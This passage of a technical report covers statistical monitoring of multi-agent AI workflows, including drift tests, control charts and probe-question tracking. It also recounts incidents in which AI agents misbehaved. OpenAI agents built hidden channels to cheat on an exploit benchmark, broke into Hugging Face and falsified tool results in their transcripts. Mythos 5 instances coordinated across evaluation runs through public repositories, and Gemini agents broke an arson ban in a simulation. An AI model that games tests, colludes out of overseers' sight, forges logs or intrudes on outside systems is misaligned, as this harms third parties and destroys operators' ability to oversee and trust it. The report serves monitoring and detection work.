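Verdict describes one world per set-up and mentions no repeats. One world can show that an outcome is possible, such as a group of Gemini agents breaking a ban on arson many times, but not how common it is. Even if 90% of all-Claude worlds turned violent, one in ten would be as peaceful as the one Verdict describes. When none of n independent runs contains a violent episode, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true proportion of violent runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 95% after one run, 26% after ten and 5% after 59.

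Recording many events within one simulated world does not make up for having too few runs, because those events can depend on one another. One feud can produce hundreds of conflicts, and ten agents that react to one another count as one observation of a group.

The same problem affects the most interesting result, the rule-breaking by Claude agents in the mixed world. Emergence attributes it to contact with other models. That may be right, but Emergence compared only two worlds, and one early theft might have set off the rest. With twenty worlds of each kind, it could fairly compare how many contained a theft by a Claude agent. It would also have to save and replay the live news, web pages and New York weather that its agents received, since a world started a month later would otherwise have different inputs. Independent repeats would be especially useful because Emergence sells agent systems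 and uses the results to argue for a different safety design.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used shared infrastructure to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

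OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test without the classifiers that block risky cyber activity in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts and automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but had applied it mainly to internal coding rather than research. Its security monitoring was working and raised several alerts. Anderson's remark that OpenAI "intentionally disabled monitoring systems" therefore claims more than OpenAI's own account does.

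| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the channel |
| 27 June | A security tool reports unusual network activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised channel, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have compromised a shared service, and take it offline |
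| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents establish a new channel |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Someone at OpenAI saw the messages two weeks after they began, but another eight weeks passed before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know how significant the messages were. More logging alone would not have solved this, because OpenAI already had some of the evidence.

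OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. However, it is about a single incident that OpenAI had already studied, and it doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms.

### How investigators rebuilt the interactions

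Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the main channel and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To trace who influenced whom, they had to match messages to agents and put events in order.

Matching was difficult partly because the agents had chosen their own names. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage and later learned that it was an agent. To check how complete their records were, they drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others, it identified an agent in the set but not the action. The investigators concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. A result of 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%.

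The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking a clock, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would place step 120 at 14:10. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. Such a method can show which day a project began but may reverse the order of two messages sent seconds apart.

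The choice of transcripts mattered even more. OpenAI initially provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search, for every agent that had used the main channel during the test, produced 1,196. Only the larger set let the investigators follow the agents' joint projects from start to finish and learn that agents had falsified some of the records.

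At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false tool results. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler examples. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false results, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

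A monitoring team can reduce this risk by keeping a second record that the agents cannot access. At the shop, the bank's statement would show a $40 payment even if the payment agent's log did not.

Another weakness was that the investigators had so much data that they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. They found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have detected one.

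### Channels missing from the log

An accurate log can still fail to show that a group of agents was involved. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders. Yet noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* reports that the company's technical timeline of 27 July described a single agent from a single run. Hugging Face could record activity on its own systems, but the agents' main channel was at OpenAI.

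AISI reported a similar problem on 4 August 2026. According to Anderson, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, using accounts that other agents had created. A run identifier would not link these agents, because each belongs to a different run. The harness has to record which agent used which account and when, because an account name alone would not identify the agent.

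A missing arrow between two agents in an interaction graph is evidence of isolation only if the log covers everything that one agent can change and the other can read. The team should list all such places, including services not intended for communication, and log who uses them. It can then test for channels by giving one agent a harmless, unique phrase and searching the other agents' inputs for it. A match shows that a channel exists, but the test can miss a channel that the agent had no reason to use.

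This test matters for baselines too. If OpenAI had collected a baseline of "isolated" agents in June, some of those agents might already have been exchanging messages.

Even a complete message log would not show how much the messages changed the agents' behaviour. Of the 533 agents that had used the channel for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, which suggests strong influence. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the channel. Agents that used the channel therefore differed from the others before they read any messages, so a fair comparison would have to match them by task.

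The incident is also an extreme case, because the agents were unusually persistent and many had impossible tasks and very large computing budgets. It shows that agents can create channels their operators did not plan, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. If agents can invent new channels, no list of channels can be complete, which is a reason to measure outcomes and output variance as well.

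## Testing whether workflow outcomes have shifted

To test for a shift in outcomes, the refund shop first decides what to count and over what period. It then compares the counts with the baseline and repeats the comparison for each type of request.

### Choosing outcomes and a time window

The shop should count how many cases fall into each result class (paid, refused or passed to a human employee). It should also calculate each case's cost, duration and number of steps from the trace, because the result class doesn't show how the agents reached the result.

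At least one outcome should depend on whether the decision was right. The shop could count how often a human employee overturns a decision after a customer appeals. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows how misleading other quality measures can be. Models tracked changing quantities, such as a budget or the stock of several warehouses, over 100-turn dialogues with a known correct answer at every turn. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, but its score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and its repeated answers became more alike.

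Reversals arrive late, however. If customers have 30 days to appeal, last week's decisions will look better than last month's because some appeals are still to come. Counting only reversals within 14 days of each decision makes the weeks comparable, but delays each week's figure by two weeks.

The window is the period over which the shop adds up results. A longer window reduces random variation but dilutes short changes. The share of refusals has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points over a day of 1,000 requests and 0.5 points over a week of 7,000. If refusals rise from 20% to 23% for a whole week, the weekly figure is more than six standard deviations above normal, while a typical day is 2.4 above. But if the rise starts on Saturday and the week ends on Sunday, the weekly figure is only 1.8 standard deviations above normal. The shop can use both windows but should choose them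 in advance, because someone who tries enough windows will eventually find one that looks unusual even if nothing has changed.

### Comparing result classes

The chi-square test compares the number of cases in each class, Oⱼ, with the number expected from the baseline, Eⱼ:

χ² = Σ (Oⱼ − Eⱼ)² / Eⱼ

Suppose that on one day the shop pays 740 requests, refuses 200 and passes 60 to a human employee. The baseline predicts 700, 200 and 100, so

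χ² = 40²/700 + 0²/200 + 40²/100 = 2.3 + 0 + 16 = 18.3.

The test has two degrees of freedom, because the total and any two counts determine the third. If nothing had changed, χ² would exceed 5.99 on 5% of days and 18.3 on about one day in 9,000. The value of 18.3 is therefore clear evidence of a shift, and most of it comes from the fall in cases passed to a human.

The calculation treats the baseline percentages as exact. If they came from a single earlier day of 1,000 requests, the shop would have to allow for chance in both samples, and χ² would fall to 11.1. The test also assumes that cases are independent. If the daily number of refusals normally varies with a standard deviation of 18 instead of the theoretical 12.6, its variance is about twice what the test assumes. Halving χ² to about 9 roughly corrects for this. Chance alone would exceed that value on one day in 90.

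Banks often use another measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether current customers still resemble those on whose records they built a credit model. If qⱼ is the baseline share of a class and pⱼ its current share, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

For the same day at the shop, the index is 0.04 × ln(0.74/0.70) + 0 − 0.04 × ln(0.06/0.10), or about 0.023. Under the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so this result would not trigger even a warning.

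The two results differ because χ² grows with the number of cases and the index does not. If the shop had received only 100 requests and split them 74, 20 and 6, the index would still be 0.023, but χ² would be 1.8, and chance alone would produce a higher value on 40% of days.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses the weaknesses of both approaches. One way to replace the index's fixed limits is to simulate many days from the baseline and set the limit at the value that only 5% of them exceed. For three classes and 1,000 requests, that limit is about 0.006, so 0.023 is nearly four times the limit. The usual limit of 0.1 would be about right for 60 requests.

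In large samples, a shift can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In one of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large only 0.15% of the time (the p-value), but few banks would care about half a percentage point.

The shop should therefore decide in advance how large a change matters, and test separately whether a change is real. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agent workflows, uses both criteria to compare success rates. A new version fails if its success rate is significantly lower and the difference reaches a chosen minimum. It passes only if there is no significant fall and the test had enough power to detect one. All other results are inconclusive, so a version cannot pass just because the sample was too small to reveal a fall. One flaw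 is that a significant fall smaller than the minimum also counts as inconclusive, however precisely the team has measured it.

The size of a change also depends on the measure. In the refund example, the two distributions overlap by 96%, but the largest relative change in any class, max |pⱼ − qⱼ| / qⱼ, is 40%, because the agents passed 60 cases to human reviewers instead of 100. If human review is the shop's main protection against fraud, the relative change is the figure that matters. The shop could set a limit of 25% for the class of cases passed to reviewers, and investigate when a change is both statistically significant and above the limit. Here it would first check whether customers had sent fewer difficult requests, then read some traces of paid cases that the agents would normally have passed on.

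### Comparing durations, costs and texts

For quantities such as duration and cost, the shop can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of baseline cases with a value of at most x, and G(x) the share of current cases. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Suppose 80% of baseline cases finish within five minutes but only 72% of today's do, and the gap is smaller at every other duration. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest gap, is then 0.08. With n and m cases in the two samples, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). For two samples of 1,000 that is 0.061, so the change is significant. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the same test on features of generated text to find out whether someone has modified a language model. The test does not suit result classes such as "paid", "refused"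 and "passed on", because they have no natural order.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can also miss a loop that affects a small share of cases. The refund R-0412 took 12 steps, five of them because a reviewer returned it. Suppose that on a normal day 900 cases take seven steps and 100 take 12. One day, reviewers return 50 of those 100 cases six times each, so each of the 50 takes 37 steps. Every case still ends with the same result as before, so χ² and the stability index are both zero. D is only 0.05, which is below the limit. The average number of steps rises by 17%, from 7.5 to 8.75. The clearest sign is the number of cases with more than 15 steps, which rises from zero to 50. It is therefore useful to count extreme cases as well as run the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

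Texts and sequences of actions need a different approach, because two of them are rarely identical. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, to compare every pair. If x and x′ are two baseline outputs, and y and y′ are two current ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the two groups come from the same distribution, outputs are about as similar across groups as within them, and the test statistic is close to zero. Similarity is measured by a function called a kernel. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses one that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. For example, a kernel that compares only the wording of refusal letters cannot detect a change in how long they took to write.

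An analyst can use a permutation test to judge whether an MMD is large. The analyst pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times and calculates the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the one between the original groups. If one note in a shared file could have influenced a whole day's cases, the analyst should shuffle whole days instead of single cases, because the cases within a day are not independent.

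MMD also works for classes. If the kernel is 1 for two cases in the same class and 0 otherwise, MMD is the sum of the squared differences in shares. For the refund day, this is 0.04² + 0.04² = 0.0032. MMD gives the rise in payments and the fall in cases passed to a human the same weight, while χ² gives the fall seven times the weight of the rise. The chi-square test is usually the better choice here because it is more sensitive to changes in small classes.

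| Method | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test | Counts of cases in classes | Detects trivial changes in large samples, and is unreliable when it expects fewer than about five cases in a class |
| Population stability index | Shares of cases in classes | Fixed limits ignore the sample size, and an empty class makes the index infinite |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Durations, costs and other ordered values | Can miss a small number of extreme cases |
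| Maximum mean discrepancy | Texts and sequences of actions | Finds only the differences that the kernel measures |

### Separating changed requests from changed behaviour

To allow for changes in the mix of requests, the shop can calculate how many refusals to expect from each day's requests. Agents normally refuse 10% of requests about damaged items and 30% of requests from customers who changed their minds. A usual day has 500 requests of each type and 200 refusals. On a day with 350 requests about damaged items and 650 from customers who changed their minds, the shop should expect 350 × 0.1 + 650 × 0.3 = 230 refusals. If agents refuse 230 requests that day, the count is 2.4 standard deviations above the usual number but equal to the number expected for that mix of requests.

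A change in the mix of requests can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose damaged items grow to two-thirds of all requests while agents begin to refuse 15% of them instead of 10%. The shop then refuses about 100 of 667 damaged-item requests and 100 of the other 333, so the total is still 200. But the 100 refusals of damaged-item requests are more than four standard deviations above the 67 expected at the old 10% rate.

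Two changes in behaviour can cancel each other out in the total, even when the requests stay the same. If refusals for damaged items rise from 50 to 80 a day and refusals for changed minds fall from 150 to 120, the total remains 200, and a chi-square test on it gives a statistic of zero. Testing each type of request separately and adding the two statistics gives 28.6 on two degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a larger value on fewer than one day in a million.

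Composite scores have a similar weakness. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index that combines measures such as agreement between agents, messages per hand-off and the share of human corrections. The index signals drift when it is below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Fewer messages per hand-off could offset an increase in human corrections, so teams using such an index should also look at its components.

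A breakdown by type only works if the types are reliable. If the intake agent assigns them, a change in how it assigns them can look like a change in customers. A type the agents do not control, such as the reason a customer selects on the order form, is safer. Very fine breakdowns also leave few cases in each group and require more tests, each of which can raise a false alarm.

When the shop plans an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same cases, so that changes in the requests don't affect the comparison. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests that receive a different type of outcome from the new version. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, 30 move from paid to refused and 30 from refused to paid. The totals stay the same, but 6% of outcomes have changed. Agents do not always decide the same case in the same way, so the shop should also run the old version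 twice. If those two runs differ on 5% of cases, a 6% difference between versions is little evidence that the update changed the outcomes. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure misses changes within an outcome type, such as a payment of $400 instead of $40.

### How many cases a test needs

To detect a rise from a rate p₀ to a rate p₁ with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, a test needs approximately this number of cases:

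n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen false alarm rate and power. For a rise in refusals from 20% to 23%, the formula gives (0.658 + 0.354)² / 0.03², or about 1,140 cases. The table also includes other changes, such as a change in how often the agents pay the same refund twice, which is a rare but serious error. The formula is inaccurate for rare events, so the last two rows use an exact calculation.

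| Change | Cases needed | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise from 20% to 23% | 1,140 | Just over a day |
| Refusals rise from 20% to 21% | 10,000 | 10 days |
| Double payments rise from 1 to 10 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Double payments rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 91,000 | 3 months |

These figures assume the shop knows its baseline precisely. If it instead compares two periods of equal length, each period needs about twice as many cases. A day without a double payment is weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to 30 in 10,000.

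The shop should investigate every case of a rare, severe outcome instead of waiting for a significant change. It can also count more frequent warning signs, such as duplicate payment requests that the bank blocks. These requests never reach a customer, like the errors that later steps stopped in Ma and colleagues' discount workflow, but they give the monitor more data.

Şenol uses the same calculation to show that a monitor can reliably detect only large drops in accuracy from a single dialogue. If a model normally gives 80% correct answers and the monitor looks at the latest 20 answers, accuracy has to fall by about 24 percentage points for an 80% chance of detection. Pooling six dialogues reduces this to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. If the monitor checks at each of 67 turns and keeps the same overall false alarm rate, the figures rise to 38, 15 and 9 points.

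### Checking day after day

A test with a 5% false alarm rate suits a single comparison, but if the shop ran it every day, it would expect about 18 false alarms a year. Control charts are designed for repeated checks.

A Shewhart chart plots one value per period and raises an alarm when that value is more than a set number of standard deviations, usually three, from the baseline mean. The three-standard-deviation limit for refusals in the first section is an example. Because the chart tests each value separately, it can miss a long series of slightly high values.

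A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. For each day, the shop calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the count differs from the baseline mean, and updates a running sum:

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in C. It is usually half the shift that the user wants to detect, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h, often 5. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects falls.

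In the following example, the baseline mean is 200 refusals, the standard deviation is 12.6, and refusals increase from day 2.

| Day | Refusals | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 214 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 219 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 209 | 0.71 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 221 | 1.66 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 216 | 1.26 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 213 | 1.03 | 4.27 |
| 8 | 222 | 1.74 | 5.51 |

No day is even two standard deviations above the mean, so a Shewhart chart would not raise an alarm, but the CUSUM raises one on day 8. C last rose from zero on day 2, which gives a rough start date for the change, so an investigator can begin with that day's traces.

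The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of periods before each chart raises an alarm. The CUSUM figures use k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the Shewhart figures use limits of three standard deviations.

| Lasting shift in the mean | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
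| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For the shop, a shift of one standard deviation means about 13 extra refusals a day. The CUSUM would detect it in ten days on average and the Shewhart chart in 44, even though the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms. A Shewhart chart would take about two months to detect the rise to 21% refusals, and a CUSUM would take about two weeks. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many users run both.

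After a repair, the shop can restart the CUSUM at half its limit instead of zero, in case the repair failed. According to the same chapter, this reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 periods to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 periods to 430.

These averages apply to independent, normally distributed values. Costs and durations are often not normally distributed, because a few cases take far longer than the rest. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, simulated strongly skewed data on charts designed to raise a false alarm every 370 periods on average. False alarms occurred every 161 periods on average with the CUSUM chart and every 55 with the Shewhart chart. Plotting daily averages or the logarithms of costs reduces the problem.

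Dependence between values is harder to correct. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a monitor for language models should look for a change in how each interaction depends on earlier ones, and that this dependence may keep changing after the first shift. As a simpler precaution, the shop could plot the difference between each day's actual refusals and the number expected from that day's requests, and calculate the standard deviation from real days.

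The baseline mean can also become outdated. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and moving baselines, using agents' answers instead of workflow outcomes.

### Error rates in tests on language models

Most published error rates come from tests on single models. They are still relevant because an unannounced change to a model can shift a workflow's outcomes.

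Gao and colleagues used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models were serving the versions that Meta had released. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected changes such as watermarking and quantization with a median power of 77% at a 5% false alarm rate. Quantization reduces a model's numerical precision to cut computing costs. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found much lower power for the same test on smaller quantized models, below 20% and usually close to 5%. A test with 5% power and a 5% false alarm rate is no better than chance. Because power can vary this much, a team should measure it on its own system before relying on a published figure.

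More detailed data can make a test much more sensitive. Some providers report the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used these in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They made 290 altered versions of five small models and measured how well each method separated altered from original models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their permutation test scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for MMD on the generated text. They then checked 189 commercial services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the share of false alarms is unknown. Such a test could show that a model in the refund shop had changed, but not that the change had affected any refunds.

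Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to workflow outcomes in *AgentProv* because they compare actions. They gave models 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, and recorded 50 choices per task. An MMD test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models. It raised no false alarms when they compared each model with itself, which is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 8%.

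Wang and colleagues then added system prompts, as a provider might, without changing the model. Their test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, while two tests based on text did so in 67% and 53%. These reports are errors if the goal is to identify the model, but someone monitoring a workflow may want to detect an unexpected prompt change. Tests on actions will raise fewer alarms about wording alone, but they may miss a new instruction that has not yet affected any choice of tool.

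CUSUM also raised alarms faster in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which used it to find the point in a text where a language model starts to make things up. At the same false alarm rate, CUSUM with learned scores took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, compared with 31 for a simpler method that judged each token separately. The CUSUM figure covers only the hallucinations it detected.

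Alarm limits set on one model may not suit another. Şenol gave each model a correct summary of the current state at every turn, which prevented the early collapse in accuracy, and made the questions harder partway through 18 of 30 dialogues. A CUSUM on accuracy, with limits set on GPT-4o-mini, detected 13 of that model's 18 changes and raised no false alarms in the 12 unchanged dialogues. With the same limits, it detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B but raised false alarms in three of the 12 unchanged dialogues.

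Combining six dialogues at a time worked better, with the CUSUM detecting all three patterns of change in both of the other models that Şenol tested. However, he had only two unchanged groups per model, and the CUSUM raised a false alarm on one of the four. Even if neither group for a model had raised an alarm, that result would be compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 78%.

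## Tracking agents' answers to fixed questions over time

An outcome test can detect a change only after it has affected results. Suppose a remark in the refund shop's shared notes leads all 20 reviewers to accept a photograph in place of a receipt. If no customer without a receipt applies that month, the split between paid, refused and passed-on cases stays the same, and so do costs and durations. The shop could find the change sooner by asking every reviewer each month whether a photograph is enough. This is a probe question, a fixed question that a monitor puts to agents repeatedly to compare their answers over time.

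*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space. The test needs only the agents' answers, so a team can use it even when a supplier keeps the model and tools secret. It extends a single-date version from *Tracking the Perspectives of Interacting Language Models* (Helm, Duderstadt, Park and Priebe, 2024). According to *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), that earlier paper showed that who communicates with whom affects how individual models and the whole group change.

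### Turning answers into a map

On each date, the monitor asks every agent the same questions. It asks each question several times because a language model's answer to the same question can vary. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor averages the lists for each agent, question and date.

If x̄ₙₘ(t) is the average list for agent n, question m and date t, the distance between agent n on date t and agent k on date s is

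D = √( Σₘ ‖x̄ₙₘ(t) − x̄ₖₘ(s)‖² ),

where ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The monitor calculates this distance for every pair of agents and dates, including the same agent on two dates.

Suppose the shop asks two reviewers the same two questions in May and June. Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the calculation, though real embeddings have hundreds.

| Reviewer and month | Average answer about receipts | Average answer about late delivery |
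|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 7, May | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Reviewer 7, June | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Reviewer 12, May | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Reviewer 12, June | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) |

Reviewer 7 moved by √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0² + 0²) = 0.5 between May and June. The distance between reviewers 7 and 12 was also 0.5 in May, but it was zero in June. Reviewer 7 now answers as reviewer 12 already did, although the distances do not show whether it learned this from reviewer 12.

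The last step is to draw a map on which each point is one agent on one date. The technique, multidimensional scaling, resembles reconstructing a map of a country from a table of distances between its towns. It looks for the positions z that minimise

Σ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)²,

the total squared gap between distances on the map and distances in the table. In the example, a line is enough, with reviewer 7 in May at 0 and the other three points at 0.5. With many agents and questions, the map is an approximation in a few dimensions, which keeps the main differences and removes much of the random variation.

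Averaging also hides how much an agent's answers vary. An agent that alternates between two extremes can have the same average as one that always gives a middling answer, so the map may not show that an agent has become erratic.

*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* gives the map some theoretical support by proving that, for a single date and under stated conditions, the estimated positions approach the true ones as the data grow. The proof does not establish how many agents, questions and repeated answers are enough.

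### Testing whether an agent has moved

An unchanged agent will still land on slightly different points each time because its answers vary. Bridgeford and Helm use a permutation test to judge whether a movement is larger than this variation would produce. In each shuffle, the monitor takes the agent's answers to each question and randomly divides them between the two dates, then places both new sets on the existing map and measures the distance between them. It keeps the original map because a new one for each shuffle could have a different orientation or number of dimensions.

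After B shuffles, of which b give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

If 19 of 999 shuffles move reviewer 7 by 0.5 or more, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

The test raises too many false alarms. Its nominal rate is 5%, but the actual rate in simulations was between 5% and 10%. This happens because the monitor fits the map to the answers in their original order and then uses the same map for the shuffled ones. To fix this, Bridgeford and Helm use half of the repeated answers to fit the map and the other half for the test. They compared both versions on 25 simulated agents, about half of which changed between two dates.

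| Answers per question | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, split | Power, original | Power, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7–10% | 4–5% | 83% | 68% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% | 91% | 78% |
| 50 | 7% | 5–6% | 97% | 94% |

Bridgeford and Helm also suggest collecting more answers to reduce false alarms, but in this simulation the original test still gave false alarms 7% of the time with 50 answers per question. Splitting the answers is therefore safer, and with 50 answers it reduces the test's power only slightly.

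The map helps because it uses information about the other agents. When Bridgeford and Helm simulated a small change, the test's power rose from 55% with two agents to 90% with 100. With five agents, it had nearly four times the power of a method that tests each question separately and combines the results. These simulations suit the method, though, because each agent has one hidden position that every question reveals from a different angle. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that they tried no other kind. Real agents might change in less orderly ways.

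A second test checks whether a whole group has changed by comparing the average distance between agents on different dates with the average distance between agents on the same date. To find out what chance would produce, it randomly swaps the two dates for about half the agents and repeats the calculation. It takes much less computation than testing every agent because it doesn't have to place anything new on the map. Its false alarm rate in simulations was close to 5%. Its power to detect a small change rose from about 50% with ten agents to over 95% with 80.

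### The simulated members of Congress

Bridgeford and Helm tried the method on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All ran on the same model, Ministral 8B. For each of 14 dates, two a year from 2018 to 2024, every agent answered 100 questions about public health, 100 about general politics and 100 about sweets, answering each question 25 times. Before each answer, the agent received the two most relevant tweets its member had posted by that date. The experiment produced over ten million answers and took about 126 hours on high-end graphics processors.

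The Covid-19 pandemic provided a test, because it should have changed what politicians wrote about health but not what they wrote about sweets. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the 13 intervals between dates by how far the agents moved on average. They compared this ranking with how close each interval was to April 2021, the midpoint of the pandemic's first two years. They measured the association with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if there is none and 1 if intervals closer to April 2021 always have larger movements.

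| Questions | Association with the pandemic period | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets | 0.01 | 0.956 |

For public health, the four intervals with the strongest evidence of change were the four in those two years. The association for public health is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between the three topics are less certain. With 13 intervals, each association has a standard error of about 0.21 if there is no true association. The 0.17 gap between public health and politics could easily be due to chance. If the two estimates are independent, the 0.50 gap between public health and sweets is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

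The agents changed on all three sets of questions, including the one about sweets, so a monitor that raised an alarm at any change would have raised many alarms about unimportant changes. With a false alarm rate of 5–10%, about five to ten of the 99 agents would also seem to have changed in each interval even if none had. The refund shop could ask reviewers about its refund rules and, as a control, about an unrelated subject, such as how to describe the weather. If the reviewers change by the same amount on both, a new model version or a general change in writing style is a more likely explanation than a new view of receipts.

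The results did not depend much on the embedding model. When Bridgeford and Helm repeated the group test with four models, the rankings of the 13 intervals had correlations above 0.99. Varying the number of tweets the agents were given, from one to three, made more difference, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.87, presumably because it changed what the agents had read.

The agents in the experiment did not converse with one another, which is an important limitation for studying emergent behaviour. The tweets do reflect human interaction, since members of Congress reply to each other and react to the same news. The model also stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a change in what agents read, but it does not show how well the method detects changes that arise from interaction between agents.

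### Condensing the group into one curve

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm and colleagues applied the method to agents that did talk to one another. They also reduced the map to a single curve, because hundreds of moving points are hard to watch for long.

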